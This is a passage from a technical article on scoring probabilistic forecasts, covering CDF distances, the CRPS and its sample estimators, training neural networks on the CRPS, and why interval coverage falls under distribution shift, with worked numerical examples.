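| −2 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.159 | 0.0185 |
| −1 | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.0185 | 0.309 | 0.0225 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.159 | 0.1165 | 0.500 | 0.0000 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.500 | 0.1165 | 0.691 | 0.0225 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.0185 | 0.841 | 0.0185 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.0005 | 0.933 | 0.0043 |
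| 4 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.0000 | 0.977 | 0.0005 |

The thresholds are one unit apart, so the sum of each column of squared differences approximates the integral. The sums are 0.271 and 0.092.

The second form gives the exact values. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s has an average absolute value of s√(2/π), or 0.798s. If the forecast is N(0, 1) and the truth is N(0, 4), then X − Y has variance 1 + 4 = 5, and E|X − Y| is 0.798 × √5 = 1.784. The difference between two draws from the forecast has variance 2, so E|X − X′| is 1.128. For two draws from the truth, E|Y − Y′| is twice that, 2.257. Subtracting half of each from E|X − Y| gives a distance of 1.784 − 0.564 − 1.128 = 0.092.

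If the truth is N(1, 1), then X − Y has mean −1 and variance 2. For a normal variable with mean m and standard deviation s, the average absolute value is

s√(2/π) exp(−m²/(2s²)) + m(2Φ(m/s) − 1),

where Φ is the standard normal CDF. The sign of m makes no difference. With m = 1 and s = √2 this is 0.879 + 0.521 = 1.399 (before rounding). Subtracting 0.564 twice gives 0.271. For a temperature forecast with a standard deviation of 2 °C that is 2 °C too low, everything doubles, and the distance is 0.54 °C.

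### Comparison with the L1 distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence

The L1 CDF distance is the integral of |F − G|. It equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average absolute difference between the quantiles of the two distributions. When the truth is N(1, 1), every quantile is off by 1, so the L1 distance is 1. When the truth is N(0, 4), a quantile at z in the forecast is at 2z in the truth, so the distance is the average of |z|, which is 0.798.

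Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses densities instead. With f for the forecast density and g for the true one, it is the average of log(g(y)/f(y)) over outcomes y from the true distribution. For two normal distributions it is

log(σ_F/σ_G) + (σ_G² + (μ_F − μ_G)²)/(2σ_F²) − 0.5,

which gives 0.5 when the truth is N(1, 1) and log(1/2) + 2 − 0.5 = 0.807 when it is N(0, 4). The next table adds a forecast that is too wide and one with the wrong shape.

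| Forecast | Truth | Coverage of 95% interval | L2 | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | N(1, 1) | 83% | 0.271 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| N(0, 1) | N(0, 4) | 67% | 0.092 | 0.798 | 0.807 |
| N(0, 4) | N(0, 1) | 99.99% | 0.092 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| Uniform, −1.6 to 1.6 | N(0, 1) | 87% | 0.004 | 0.128 | infinite |

The measures disagree about which of the first two forecasts is worse. The L2 distance is three times as large for the misplaced forecast as for the narrow one, whereas the L1 distances are fairly close, and both KL divergence and 95% coverage rank the narrow forecast as worse. Much of this is because the L2 distance squares the gap between the CDFs, which shrinks small gaps the most proportionally. The gap reaches 0.38 for the misplaced forecast but only 0.16 for the narrow one, where it extends over a longer range. Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions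 of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, prove that for normal distributions the L2 distance gives errors of spread less weight than the L1 distance does.

If the truth is N(0, 1), a forecast with half the correct standard deviation has an L2 distance of 0.046, and one with double the correct standard deviation has 0.092. The L2 distance thus penalizes overconfidence by a factor of 2 half as much as underconfidence by the same factor, which matters for anyone worried about overconfident models. KL divergence is instead larger for the overconfident forecast, at 0.807 compared with 0.318 for the underconfident one.

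The uniform forecast is too wide in the middle and has no tails. Resin and colleagues use this pair of forecast and true distribution as an example. The forecast's 80% interval contains 79.9% of outcomes, so checking coverage at that level alone would not reveal the error. Its 50% interval contains 58% of outcomes and its 95% interval contains 87%. The L2 distance is above zero, but at 0.004 it is easy to overlook. KL divergence is infinite because 11% of outcomes fall where the forecast density is zero.

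However, KL divergence does not account for how far off a forecast is. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 4 °C. A uniform forecast from 4 to 5 °C and another from 14 to 15 °C both have infinite KL divergence, but their L2 distances are 0.67 and 10.67 °C. For most purposes, the nearer forecast is much better.

You can't tell from a distance alone what kind of error produced it, so Resin and colleagues split the L1 and L2 distances into parts for shift and dispersion. For the L1 distance, they compare the central intervals of the two distributions at each coverage level. The dispersion part is the difference in length, and the shift part is twice the distance that one interval must move to lie inside the other. They halve both parts and integrate over all levels. When they split the L2 distances for climate models' predictions of temperature extremes, they found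 that most models had a systematic bias, upward in some and downward in others, and that most had too much spread.

### When the true distribution is available

A simulation provides G directly. With real data, an analyst can estimate G only from many outcomes at the same input, such as repeated measurements of one object. If n independent outcomes are available, the share of them at or below t is an estimate of G(t), but its sampling error adds

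(1/n) ∫ G(1 − G) dt

to the expected distance. For a standard normal truth the integral is 0.564. Even a perfect forecast then has an expected distance of 0.056 with 10 outcomes and 0.0056 with 100. With 10 outcomes, this surplus is more than half of the distance produced by doubling the standard deviation.

The surplus does not depend on F, so it does not change the expected difference between two forecasts' distances. This holds even with only one outcome per input, when the distance becomes the CRPS.

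The L1 distance lacks this property. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a model predicts the same probability of rain, p, every day. If y is 1 on rainy days and 0 otherwise, the L1 distance between the forecast and one outcome is |p − y|. Its average is 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 0, so a model trained to minimize this distance would always predict a zero probability of rain. The average squared distance, 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², is lowest at the correct value, p = 0.3.

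Bellemare and colleagues prove that, among distances that integrate some power of |F − G|, only the one that uses the square gives gradients that are correct on average when training uses samples. They also trained networks to predict the release year of songs from 90 audio features. Networks trained on the Wasserstein distance to single outcomes did significantly worse than networks trained on the L2 distance, which had the lowest error even in Wasserstein distance.

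### The distance as a training objective

Several research groups had built models of fine-particle air pollution, and the models disagreed from place to place. In *Adaptive and Calibrated Ensemble Learning with Dependent Tail-free Process* (2018), Jeremiah Liu, John Paisley, Marianthi-Anna Kioumourtzoglou and Brent Coull combined such models with weights that vary by location. Their method approximates a Bayesian posterior. Its training objective is the usual KL divergence between the approximation and the posterior, plus the L2 distance between the predictive CDF and a step at each observed outcome. For a single outcome, the last term in the second form above is zero, and the other terms can be estimated using draws from the predictive distribution.

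The authors tested the method on a simulated curve with a slow trend and fast local wiggles. They trained four simple regression models, none of which fitted the whole curve, and then fitted each way of combining them to 20 new points. Over 100 repetitions, the new method had a root mean squared error of 0.153, compared with 0.372 for a plain average of the four models and 0.269 for fixed weights chosen by cross-validation. The authors also trained their model with and without the added distance, and report that including it brought coverage visibly closer to nominal across levels. They show this only in a plot for one simulated problem, so it is uncertain how much the distance would help elsewhere.

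### The Bayesian nonparametric ensemble

Changing the training objective does not help if the model can't represent the true noise. The Bayesian nonparametric ensemble, which Liu, Kioumourtzoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate Uncertainty Estimation and Decomposition in Ensemble Learning*, introduced the next year, addresses this in three steps:

1. Combine the predictions of existing models in a weighted sum, with normal noise.
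2. Add a Gaussian process that corrects errors in the mean that the existing models share.
3. Pass the resulting normal CDF through a flexible increasing function that corrects its shape.

For example, if the normal CDF is 0.10 at some temperature but 20% of outcomes at similar inputs fall below that temperature, the function in step 3 should map 0.10 to about 0.20. This lets the model represent skewed or heavy-tailed noise. Far from the training data, both corrections fade and the model returns to the original ensemble with normal noise, so step 3 does little to correct a wrong noise assumption there.

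The paper's consistency theorem concerns the L2 norm of F − G, the square root of the L2 CDF distance. It shows that as the sample grows, the posterior probability of CDFs farther than a certain radius from the truth tends to zero, and the radius itself shrinks to zero. When the true CDF is continuous, the coverage of the model's intervals therefore also approaches nominal at every level. The theorem assumes that the data come from the true distribution and that the prior can approximate it. It does not give the size of the error at any given sample size.

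The experiment reports the L1 distance, summed over inputs, instead of the L2 distance. This is still relevant to the theorem because a small L1 distance implies a small L2 distance. The gap between two CDFs never exceeds 1, so its square is never larger than the gap itself. The L1 distance is at least as large as the error in the predicted mean, so it partly measures the accuracy of the point prediction again. In the experiment, the L1 distance and the point prediction error changed in similar ways.

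Liu and colleagues used a simulated time series with few observations in some stretches and heavy-tailed noise that varied in spread and skewness. They varied the sample size from 100 to 1,000 and repeated each setting 50 times. They compared the full model with a version without step 3, deep ensembles, a kernel estimator of the conditional distribution, a Bayesian mixture of experts, and Bayesian stacking, which combines models with fixed weights.

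As the amount of data grew, the errors of stacking and of the version without step 3 levelled off at a relatively high value because neither method could represent how the noise changed. For example, if the noise has standard deviation 1 at half of the inputs and 3 at the other half, a model that assumes 2 everywhere has an average L2 distance of 0.074 even if it predicts every mean perfectly.

The more flexible methods kept improving. Deep ensembles were among the three best methods overall but did worse than the other two in small samples, which the authors attribute to unstable training. The full model and the kernel estimator performed about equally well. The case for the ensemble over the kernel estimator therefore rests on problems with more inputs, where kernel estimators usually perform poorly. This experiment did not test any such problems.

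### The spatial version

In *Spatially Adaptive Ensemble Learning with Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, Li, Liu and colleagues let the weights vary by location and replaced the free-form correction of step 3 with adjustable spread and skewness at each location. For their simulations, they report the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) and coverage, but no distance between CDFs, although the true distributions were known.

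In a time-series simulation, both models were trained on one window and tested on a wider one. As the sample grew from 10 to 1,000 points, the negative log-likelihood over the wider window fell from 0.55 to 0.22 for the full model, but only from 0.75 to 0.64 for the version without the noise correction. The wrong noise assumption again left an error that more data barely reduced. Inside the training window, the coverage of 95% intervals showed the effect of a very small sample but, measured at that one level, almost nothing about the shape of the noise. With 10 points, coverage was 92.6% for the full model and 90.0% for the version without the correction, and with 1,000 points it was 96.2% and 95.8%.

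In a two-dimensional simulation, the test region was a square with sides 25% longer than those of the training region. Each result is the average of 100 repetitions:

| Method | Training region, n = 25 | Whole test region, n = 25 | Training region, n = 1,000 | Whole test region, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian stacking | 96.5% | 90.8% | 95.7% | 90.7% |
| Generalised additive ensemble | 99.6% | 92.5% | 100.0% | 92.9% |
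| Adaptive model averaging | 94.0% | 84.9% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| Without noise correction | 94.5% | 87.6% | 95.2% | 88.5% |
| Full model | 95.7% | 93.0% | 96.3% | 93.4% |

Every method's coverage fell on the larger region, and it hardly improved with forty times as much data from the training region. The averages understate the loss outside the training region because they also include points inside it. If the test points are spread evenly, 36% of them lie outside. With 1,000 training points, coverage outside the training region would then be about 88% for the full model, 77% without the noise correction and 70% for adaptive model averaging.

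The full model's advantage came with wider distributions where data were missing. According to the paper's sharpness figures, its distributions were narrower than those of the uncorrected version inside the training region, but wider on average over the whole region. Width also explains why stacking had better coverage than the uncorrected version over the whole region. At n = 1,000, stacking's mean squared error was about six times that of the uncorrected version, and its distributions were much wider.

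The real application used fine-particle measurements from New England in 2011, with groups of monitors held out for testing. The 95% intervals of the full model contained 96.1% of the held-out values, compared with 94.1% for stacking. All of the reported percentages are multiples of 1/51, so there were probably 51 test values, and the difference is one measurement. The L2 distance to the true distribution can't be computed here because each monitor has only one annual value.

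## CRPS: scoring a whole distribution against one outcome

Outside simulations, there is usually only one outcome per input, so nobody can compute the L2 CDF distance between a forecast and the true CDF G. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) replaces G with the one CDF that the data supply, a step from 0 to 1 at the observed outcome y:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt.

The symbol 1{t ≥ y} stands for 1 at thresholds t at or above y and for 0 at thresholds below it. A lower score is better, and the score has the unit of the outcome. (Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, put a minus sign in front, so higher is better there.)

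Suppose a model returns four equally likely temperatures, 1, 2, 4 and 7 °C, and the station then measures 3 °C. The predictive CDF rises by 0.25 at each of the four values:

| Thresholds | F | Step | Squared difference | Times length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 °C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 2 to 3 °C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 to 4 °C | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 7 °C | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |

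The last column adds up to a CRPS of 0.75 °C.

### Equivalent forms

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, coded as 1 or 0. The temperature forecast with mean 3 °C and standard deviation 2 °C gives a frost probability of 0.067. Its Brier score for frost is 0.87 if the temperature is at or below zero and 0.004 if it isn't. Lindgren (2026) points out in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* that the integrand of the CRPS is this score for the event "at most t". The CRPS therefore integrates the Brier score over all thresholds t.

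A second form uses absolute differences:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − 0.5 E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. It follows from the corresponding form of the L2 distance. When the "true" distribution is a single point, two draws from it never differ, and the third term of that formula disappears. In the example, the four temperatures lie 2 °C from the outcome on average. The average difference over all 16 ordered pairs is 2.5 °C, and 2 − 1.25 is again 0.75.

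The third form integrates the pinball loss, the loss used in quantile regression, over all levels τ from 0 to 1 and doubles the result. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) lists this derivation alongside the other two. The forecast of 1 °C is the quantile for levels up to 0.25, 2 °C is the quantile for levels from 0.25 to 0.5, and so on. After doubling, the four ranges of levels contribute 0.125, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.25, for a total of 0.75.

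If a forecast puts all its probability on one value, its draws never differ, and the CRPS becomes the absolute error. The CRPS can therefore score a network that returns a single number on the same scale as one that returns a distribution.

### The score of a normal distribution

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ for the standard normal density and CDF, it is

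CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ].

For N(0, 1) and an outcome of 0, the first term is zero and the score is 2 × 0.3989 − 0.5642 = 0.234. For an outcome of 2, the score is 2 × 0.9545 + 2 × 0.0540 − 0.5642 = 1.453. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) gives formulas for many other families of distributions.

A perfectly centred forecast scores 0.234 rather than 0 because it states uncertainty. In the temperature example, if the outcome is exactly 3 °C, the distribution has a CRPS of 0.47 °C and a bare forecast of 3 °C scores 0. The distribution scores better than the bare forecast once the outcome is more than about 0.52 °C away from 3 °C. If the stated distribution is correct, its average score is 1.13 °C, compared with 1.60 °C for the bare forecast.

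### Why the true distribution scores best

Suppose that outcomes at an input follow the true CDF G. The expected CRPS of a forecast F then splits into two parts, and Lindgren derives them as follows:

1. Expand the square in the definition. A step takes only the values 0 and 1 and so equals its own square, which gives F² − 2F × 1{t ≥ y} + 1{t ≥ y}.
2. Average over outcomes. The average of 1{t ≥ y} is the probability that y is at most t, which is G(t). This leaves F² − 2FG + G.
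3. Add and subtract G². The result is (F − G)² + G(1 − G).
4. Integrate over t:

expected CRPS = ∫ (F − G)² dt + ∫ G(1 − G) dt.

The first part is the L2 CDF distance between forecast and truth. The second part depends only on G and is the average score of a perfect forecast. Since the identity holds at every input, it also holds for the average over a test set.

For the forecast N(0, 1), the expected score is 0.271 + 0.564 = 0.835 if the truth is N(1, 1), and 0.092 + 1.128 = 1.220 if the truth is N(0, 4). The forecast is closer to the second truth (0.092 against 0.271) but scores worse there because the outcomes are noisier. A rise in average CRPS after a distribution shift therefore does not by itself show that the forecasts have moved further from the truth.

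The first part is zero only if F equals G, so a forecaster can get the lowest expected score only by reporting the true distribution. A score with this property is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery require the distributions to have a finite mean. Without this condition, the second part can be infinite, in which case every forecast has an infinite expected score and good forecasts can't be distinguished from bad ones.

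Plausible formulas often fail this test. One early proposal added the predicted variance to the squared error, which penalizes both error and vagueness. Its expected value is σ_G² + (μ_G − μ_F)² + σ_F², which is lowest when the forecaster states the right mean and no uncertainty. The first term of the CRPS, E|X − y|, has the same flaw on its own, since its expected value is lowest when all draws equal the median of the outcomes. Subtracting half the average absolute difference between two independent draws removes the flaw.

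### Comparing two forecasts without knowing the truth

Subtracting the scores of two forecasts for the same outcomes cancels the term that depends on G. The average difference in CRPS therefore estimates the difference between the forecasts' L2 distances to the truth, even though G is unknown, but it does not estimate either distance separately.

Lindgren recommends computing the standard error from the difference between the two forecasts' scores on each test case, because both scores depend on the same outcome. If the truth is N(0, 1), the L2 distances of the correct forecast and of N(0, 4), which is too wide, differ by 0.092. With 100 independent outcomes, the standard error of the average paired difference is about 0.015, so the test would nearly always identify the better forecast. If each forecast were scored on its own 100 outcomes, the standard error would be about 0.047. As with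 coverage, dependence between test cases makes these standard errors too small.

### Estimating the score from samples

Many networks return draws instead of a formula. Given m draws x₁ to x_m, the plain estimator treats them as the whole distribution:

(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The double sum runs over all m² pairs, including the m pairs that match a draw with itself. Those differences are always zero and pull the average down. The fair estimator divides by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m², so it averages only over pairs of different draws. For the four temperatures above, this raises the second term from 1.25 to 1.67 and lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.33 °C.

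If the draws are independent, the fair estimator is correct on average for any m of at least 2, while the plain one is too high on average by 0.5 E|X − X′|/m. For draws from N(0, 1), the excess is 0.564/m, or 0.056 with ten draws. A small sample of draws therefore scores worse on average than a large one from the same model. The excess also grows with the spread of the forecast, so a forecast that is too narrow can get a lower plain score than a correct one. If the truth is N(0, 1) and the model draws from a normal distribution with mean 0, the expected plain score with ten draws is lowest at a standard deviation of 0.83, where the model's 95% intervals contain 89% of outcomes. With two draws, the score is lowest at a standard deviation of 0.38, where the intervals contain 54% of outcomes.

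Kelen, Jung and colleagues (2025) write in *Distribution-Free Data Uncertainty for Neural Network Regression* that the plain estimator makes a model underconfident. But Roberts (2026) writes in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* that it rewards overconfidence, and the calculation above supports Roberts.

The plain estimator still has uses. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) evaluates a global weather model with it because the model's draws come from several separately trained networks and so are not independent draws from one distribution. The plain score also evaluates the finite set of draws that users receive, whereas the fair score estimates what an infinite set would score. With 50 draws from a correct forecast, the excess is only 2% of the score.

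Comparing all pairs becomes slow for large samples. With the draws sorted from x₍₁₎ to x₍ₘ₎, the fair estimator equals

(2/(m(m − 1))) Σ (x₍ᵢ₎ − y)((m − 1) 1{y < x₍ᵢ₎} − i + 1).

Kelen and colleagues derived this version, which takes on the order of m log m steps instead of m².

### Estimating the score from a few quantiles

When a model returns quantiles, the CRPS can be approximated using the third form, as twice the average pinball loss over the available levels. The error depends on the levels. For a correct N(0, 1) forecast, the nine levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 give an expected score of 0.617 instead of 0.564, which is 9% too high, because they leave out the tails, where the pinball loss is small. Nine levels at the midpoints of nine equal slices of the range from 0 to 1 (1/18, 3/18, ..., 17/18) give 0.569, less than 1% too high.

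The error can be larger for individual outcomes. With the levels from 0.1 to 0.9, an outcome of 2 scores 1.602 instead of 1.453. The approximation is still proper, because the true quantiles minimize each expected pinball loss. But it is not strictly proper, since two forecasts with the same nine quantiles get the same score however much their tails differ.

### Comparison with the logarithmic score

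The logarithmic score of a forecast with density f is −log f(y). It is the negative log-likelihood that Gaussian output heads usually minimize in training. It is strictly proper too, and its expected excess over the score of the true distribution is the KL divergence. For N(0, 1), the two scores are:

| Outcome | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 4.44 | 13.42 |
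| 10 | 9.44 | 50.92 |

When the outcome is far from the forecast, the CRPS grows by about one unit for each additional unit of distance between them, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes. For a normal forecast, the logarithmic score grows with the square of the distance.

This changes which forecast scores best when there are outliers. Suppose 99% of outcomes follow N(0, 1), 1% equal 10, and the forecast must be a normal distribution centred at 0. The expected logarithmic score is lowest at a standard deviation of 1.41, where the 95% interval contains 99.4% of the ordinary outcomes. The expected CRPS is lowest at 1.02, where the interval contains about 95% of them. The CRPS therefore leads to the better forecast if the outliers are faulty readings, but if they are real floods or heatwaves, it leads to a forecast in which such events are practically impossible.

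*Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) finds that the CRPS is less sensitive to outliers than the logarithmic score for normal distributions, but not for every distribution. Even for normal distributions the CRPS is not strictly robust, because a distant enough outcome can make it arbitrarily large. Truncating the logarithmic score limits the penalty for outliers but makes the score improper, as happened when the FluSight influenza forecasting challenge truncated it at −10 (with higher scores better). If an outcome's stated probability was already low enough to score −10, a forecaster could reduce it to zero without penalty and assign the freed probability to other outcomes.

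The logarithmic score also needs a density, which many forecasts lack. A rain forecast, for example, usually puts a positive probability on exactly 0 mm. When recorded outcomes take only certain values, such as temperatures rounded to 0.1 °C, a forecaster can place a very narrow spike of density on each possible value and improve the logarithmic score almost without limit. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a 2005 contest on predictive uncertainty. Narrowing the spikes hardly changes the CDF, so it hardly changes the CRPS.

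The CRPS, like the L2 distance, gives more weight to cases that are hard to predict. If the true standard deviation is 1 °C at one station and 5 °C at another, forecasting twice the true standard deviation raises the expected CRPS by 0.09 °C at the first station and 0.46 °C at the second. The expected logarithmic score rises by 0.32 at both. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) calls this property of the CRPS scale dependence.

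Users who care about extremes can multiply the integrand of the CRPS by a weight that depends on the threshold t. A fruit grower might count only thresholds below 0 °C. According to *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the guide to the scoringrules software library, such a score remains proper. The grower can compute it by replacing every temperature above zero with zero, in both forecast and outcome, and then taking the ordinary CRPS. Weighting by the outcome instead, such as by scoring only the mornings on which frost occurred, makes the score improper, because a forecaster could do better by predicting frost every day.

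### Training networks on the CRPS

Because the true distribution minimizes the expected CRPS, the score can serve as a training loss. For a Gaussian output head, the closed form replaces the negative log-likelihood, and Rasp and Lerch trained their temperature networks this way. Training adjusts the weights according to the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with each output. When an outcome lies 10 standard deviations from the mean of a forecast with σ = 1, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood has size 10 for the mean and 99 for the standard deviation. For the CRPS, the sizes are 1 and 0.56, and the gradient for the mean never exceeds 1, however small σ is.

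*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) tests how this affects models that reuse their own predictions as inputs over many steps. Training on the CRPS stayed numerically finite for every system and horizon tested, while the logarithmic score could produce gradients orders of magnitude larger.

The sample form of the score allows training without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Kelen and colleagues motivate this with rain. An expected 10 mm may mean a certain 10 mm, or a 10% chance of a deadly storm with 100 mm, and a single normal distribution represents the second case badly. Their network works as follows:

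1. The first part of the network turns the input x into an internal representation, once.
2. The second part receives this representation together with random noise and returns one draw.
3. The second part repeats this with fresh noise until there are enough draws.
4. The loss is the fair CRPS of the draws against the one observed outcome.

The term E|X − y| pulls the draws toward the outcome, and the term with E|X − X′| pushes them apart. One outcome per input is enough because the network uses the same weights for similar inputs, so it learns the spread from neighbouring cases. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the true distribution of y given x minimises the loss. Like other single networks, a network trained this way captures the noise but not the uncertainty about f.

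Kelen and colleagues regard mixture density networks, which return a weighted sum of normal distributions, as among the strongest existing competing methods. Their careful implementation scored much better than earlier papers had reported, so some apparent advantages of newer methods over mixture density networks may come from comparisons with weak implementations.

Language models that output numbers can use the threshold form of the CRPS. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) considers labels on a grid of possible values, where the CRPS is a sum over thresholds. Computing every term would take a lot of computation because each threshold needs its own pass through the model. The method instead samples a few thresholds and divides each term by the probability of having chosen its threshold, which makes the loss and its gradient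 correct on average.

We know only partly how much data such training needs. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) cites a result by Pic and colleagues on how fast the expected CRPS can approach its minimum as data grow. The best achievable rate is, surprisingly, of the same order as the best rate for predicting a single number.

### Where training on the CRPS goes wrong

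Training usually uses very few draws per example, often two, to save computation. With so few, the plain estimator would produce forecasts that are far too narrow, which is a reason to use the fair one. However, *DLESyM-Ocean* (Espinosa, Cresswell-Clay and colleagues, 2026) shows that the fair score can stay constant as the draws move. If two draws lie on either side of the outcome, their fair score is exactly zero, whether they are 1 °C or 100 °C apart. If both lie above it, the score is the error of the nearer draw, and the farther one gets no gradient.

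Larger samples have the same weakness at their highest and lowest values. In the example with 1, 2, 4 and 7 °C, moving the top value from 7 to 70 °C leaves the fair score at 0.33 °C, while the plain score rises from 0.75 to 4.69 °C. Averaged over many outcomes, the fair score is still lowest at the true distribution, so the flat regions are a problem for training but not for evaluation.

*AIFS-CRPS* (2024) introduced the usual remedy, the almost fair CRPS, which is a weighted average of the two estimators. Espinosa and colleagues apply the same idea to their ocean model, with two draws and 95% of the weight on the fair version. This mixture has a small bias, and in the normal example above it would be lowest at a standard deviation of 0.95 instead of 1.

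A more serious failure occurs when the draws depend on each other. Roberts studied methods that correct the draws of a weather simulation jointly, so that each corrected draw depends on all the others. In a simplified version, the original draws were already perfect, and the correction could only shift their average and stretch them away from it. Minimizing the expected fair CRPS of ten draws stretched them until their spread was 24% too large for the error of their average, and the expected fair score fell to 0.556, below the true distribution's 0.564. With three draws, the spread was 2.4 times too large.

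A score better than perfect suggests that the estimator no longer measures the CRPS. Stretching pushes draws from the same set further apart than independent draws would be. The fair estimator computes its spread term from these gaps, so it subtracts too much. The plain estimator did less damage here. With ten draws, it kept the spread in line with the error, but the total variance of the corrected forecasts was about 10% lower than that of the outcomes.

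Roberts found the same problem in a real network that exchanges information between draws. When trained on nine draws, the network had a spread about 20% larger than its error. It also appeared to improve two-to-six-week forecasts of departures from the seasonal average, but the gain disappeared when Roberts applied the network to 100 draws. A network that processed each draw separately gave nearly the same results whether it trained on three draws or nine.

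When a model predicts many quantities at once, averaging their separate CRPS values ignores how the quantities vary together. For example, if a model produces 50 joint draws of tomorrow's temperature at two neighbouring stations, shuffling the draws at one station changes neither station's CRPS, but many of the pairs then combine a mild morning at one station with a hard frost at the other. For this reason, *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Time Series* (2026) uses the CRPS only to train the part of its model that describes each quantity separately.

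The energy score extends the CRPS to several quantities by replacing absolute differences with distances between vectors. It is strictly proper for the joint distribution, but Espinosa and colleagues report that computing it over the whole globe made training unstable, so they compute it on patches of three by three grid cells. A network's design can also help it learn joint distributions. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes a model that learned realistic joint distributions even though it was trained only on CRPS values computed separately for each quantity, with two draws per example. Its noise enters through the network's parameters, so one random draw affects all locations together. The loss did not enforce realistic joint distributions, so a network with a different design might not learn them.

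The CRPS can also stay nearly constant while a model overfits. *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (2026) continued to train a mixture density network for 62 passes through the data after its likelihood on held-out data had peaked. The held-out negative log-likelihood worsened by 1.53% and the CRPS by only 0.18%. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the log-likelihood has no natural zero and scored four quantities jointly, while the CRPS was averaged over scores for each quantity separately. The same paper cites a particle-physics study by Baattrup and colleagues in which two models had similar CRPS values but clearly different coverage.

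## Why nominal coverage fails when the data change

### A different mix of inputs

Marginal coverage is an average of the coverage at single inputs. If c(x) is the probability that the interval at x contains the outcome, then

marginal coverage = ∫ c(x) p(x) dx.

Marginal coverage is an average over the inputs, so covariate shift, which changes p(x), can change it even if the network, its intervals and the distribution of y given x stay the same. Suppose that 90% of inputs are familiar, with coverage of 0.98, and 10% are unfamiliar, with coverage of 0.68. Marginal coverage is then 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95. If the shift makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs equally common, it falls to 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.83.

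Split conformal prediction with constant width can produce exactly these numbers. Suppose the errors are normal with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 1 °C for familiar inputs and 2.34 °C for unfamiliar ones. With plenty of calibration data in the 90:10 mix, the method gives intervals of plus or minus 2.33 °C. These are too wide for familiar inputs and too narrow for unfamiliar ones, and the resulting overcoverage and undercoverage cancel only for that mix.

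The loss in coverage equals the change in the share of unfamiliar inputs times the gap in coverage between the two groups, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Intervals with equal coverage at every x would lose no coverage, but no method can guarantee such intervals without assumptions. A new mix of the two groups can't push coverage below that of the worse group, so if the model's intervals contained only half of the outcomes in use, the change in shares could not be the whole explanation.

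### Errors that grow faster than the stated spread

Coverage at a single input can also fall. Suppose the network states a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, while outcomes really follow a normal distribution with mean μ + b and standard deviation σ. The 95% interval contains y if y − μ lies between −1.96s and 1.96s. Subtracting the bias b and dividing by σ turns y − μ into a standard normal variable, so

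coverage = Φ((1.96s − b)/σ) − Φ((−1.96s − b)/σ).

With s = 1, the formula gives:

| Bias b | True standard deviation σ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 92% |
| 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 48% |
| 3 | 1 | 15% |
| 0 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 2 | 29% |

Coverage depends only on the ratios b/s and σ/s, so it stays the same if a shift doubles the bias, the noise and the stated standard deviation together. For the temperature forecast with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a bias of 4 °C gives b/s = 2 and reduces coverage to 48%.

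Small biases barely reduce coverage. At b = 0.25 it is still 94.3%, which is hard to distinguish from 95% in a test with 1,000 cases. Up to about b = 2, each doubling of the bias roughly quadruples the loss of coverage. A bias that was almost undetectable in testing can therefore severely reduce coverage if a shift makes it eight times as large. Once the bias is large, extra noise increases coverage by moving some outcomes back into the interval. At b = 3, coverage is 15% with σ = 1 and 29% with σ = 2.

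### Why the stated spread stays small

A network with a Gaussian output head learns its noise function σ(x) from the errors it makes on training data. In *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) trained such a network on data from y = x sin(x) + 0.3ε₁ + 0.3xε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent standard normal variables and x lies between 0 and 10. The true noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 at x = 0 and 3.0 at x = 10. Within this range, the network fitted the mean almost perfectly but clearly underestimated the noise. Outside it, the predicted mean was wrong, yet the predicted standard deviation did not grow.

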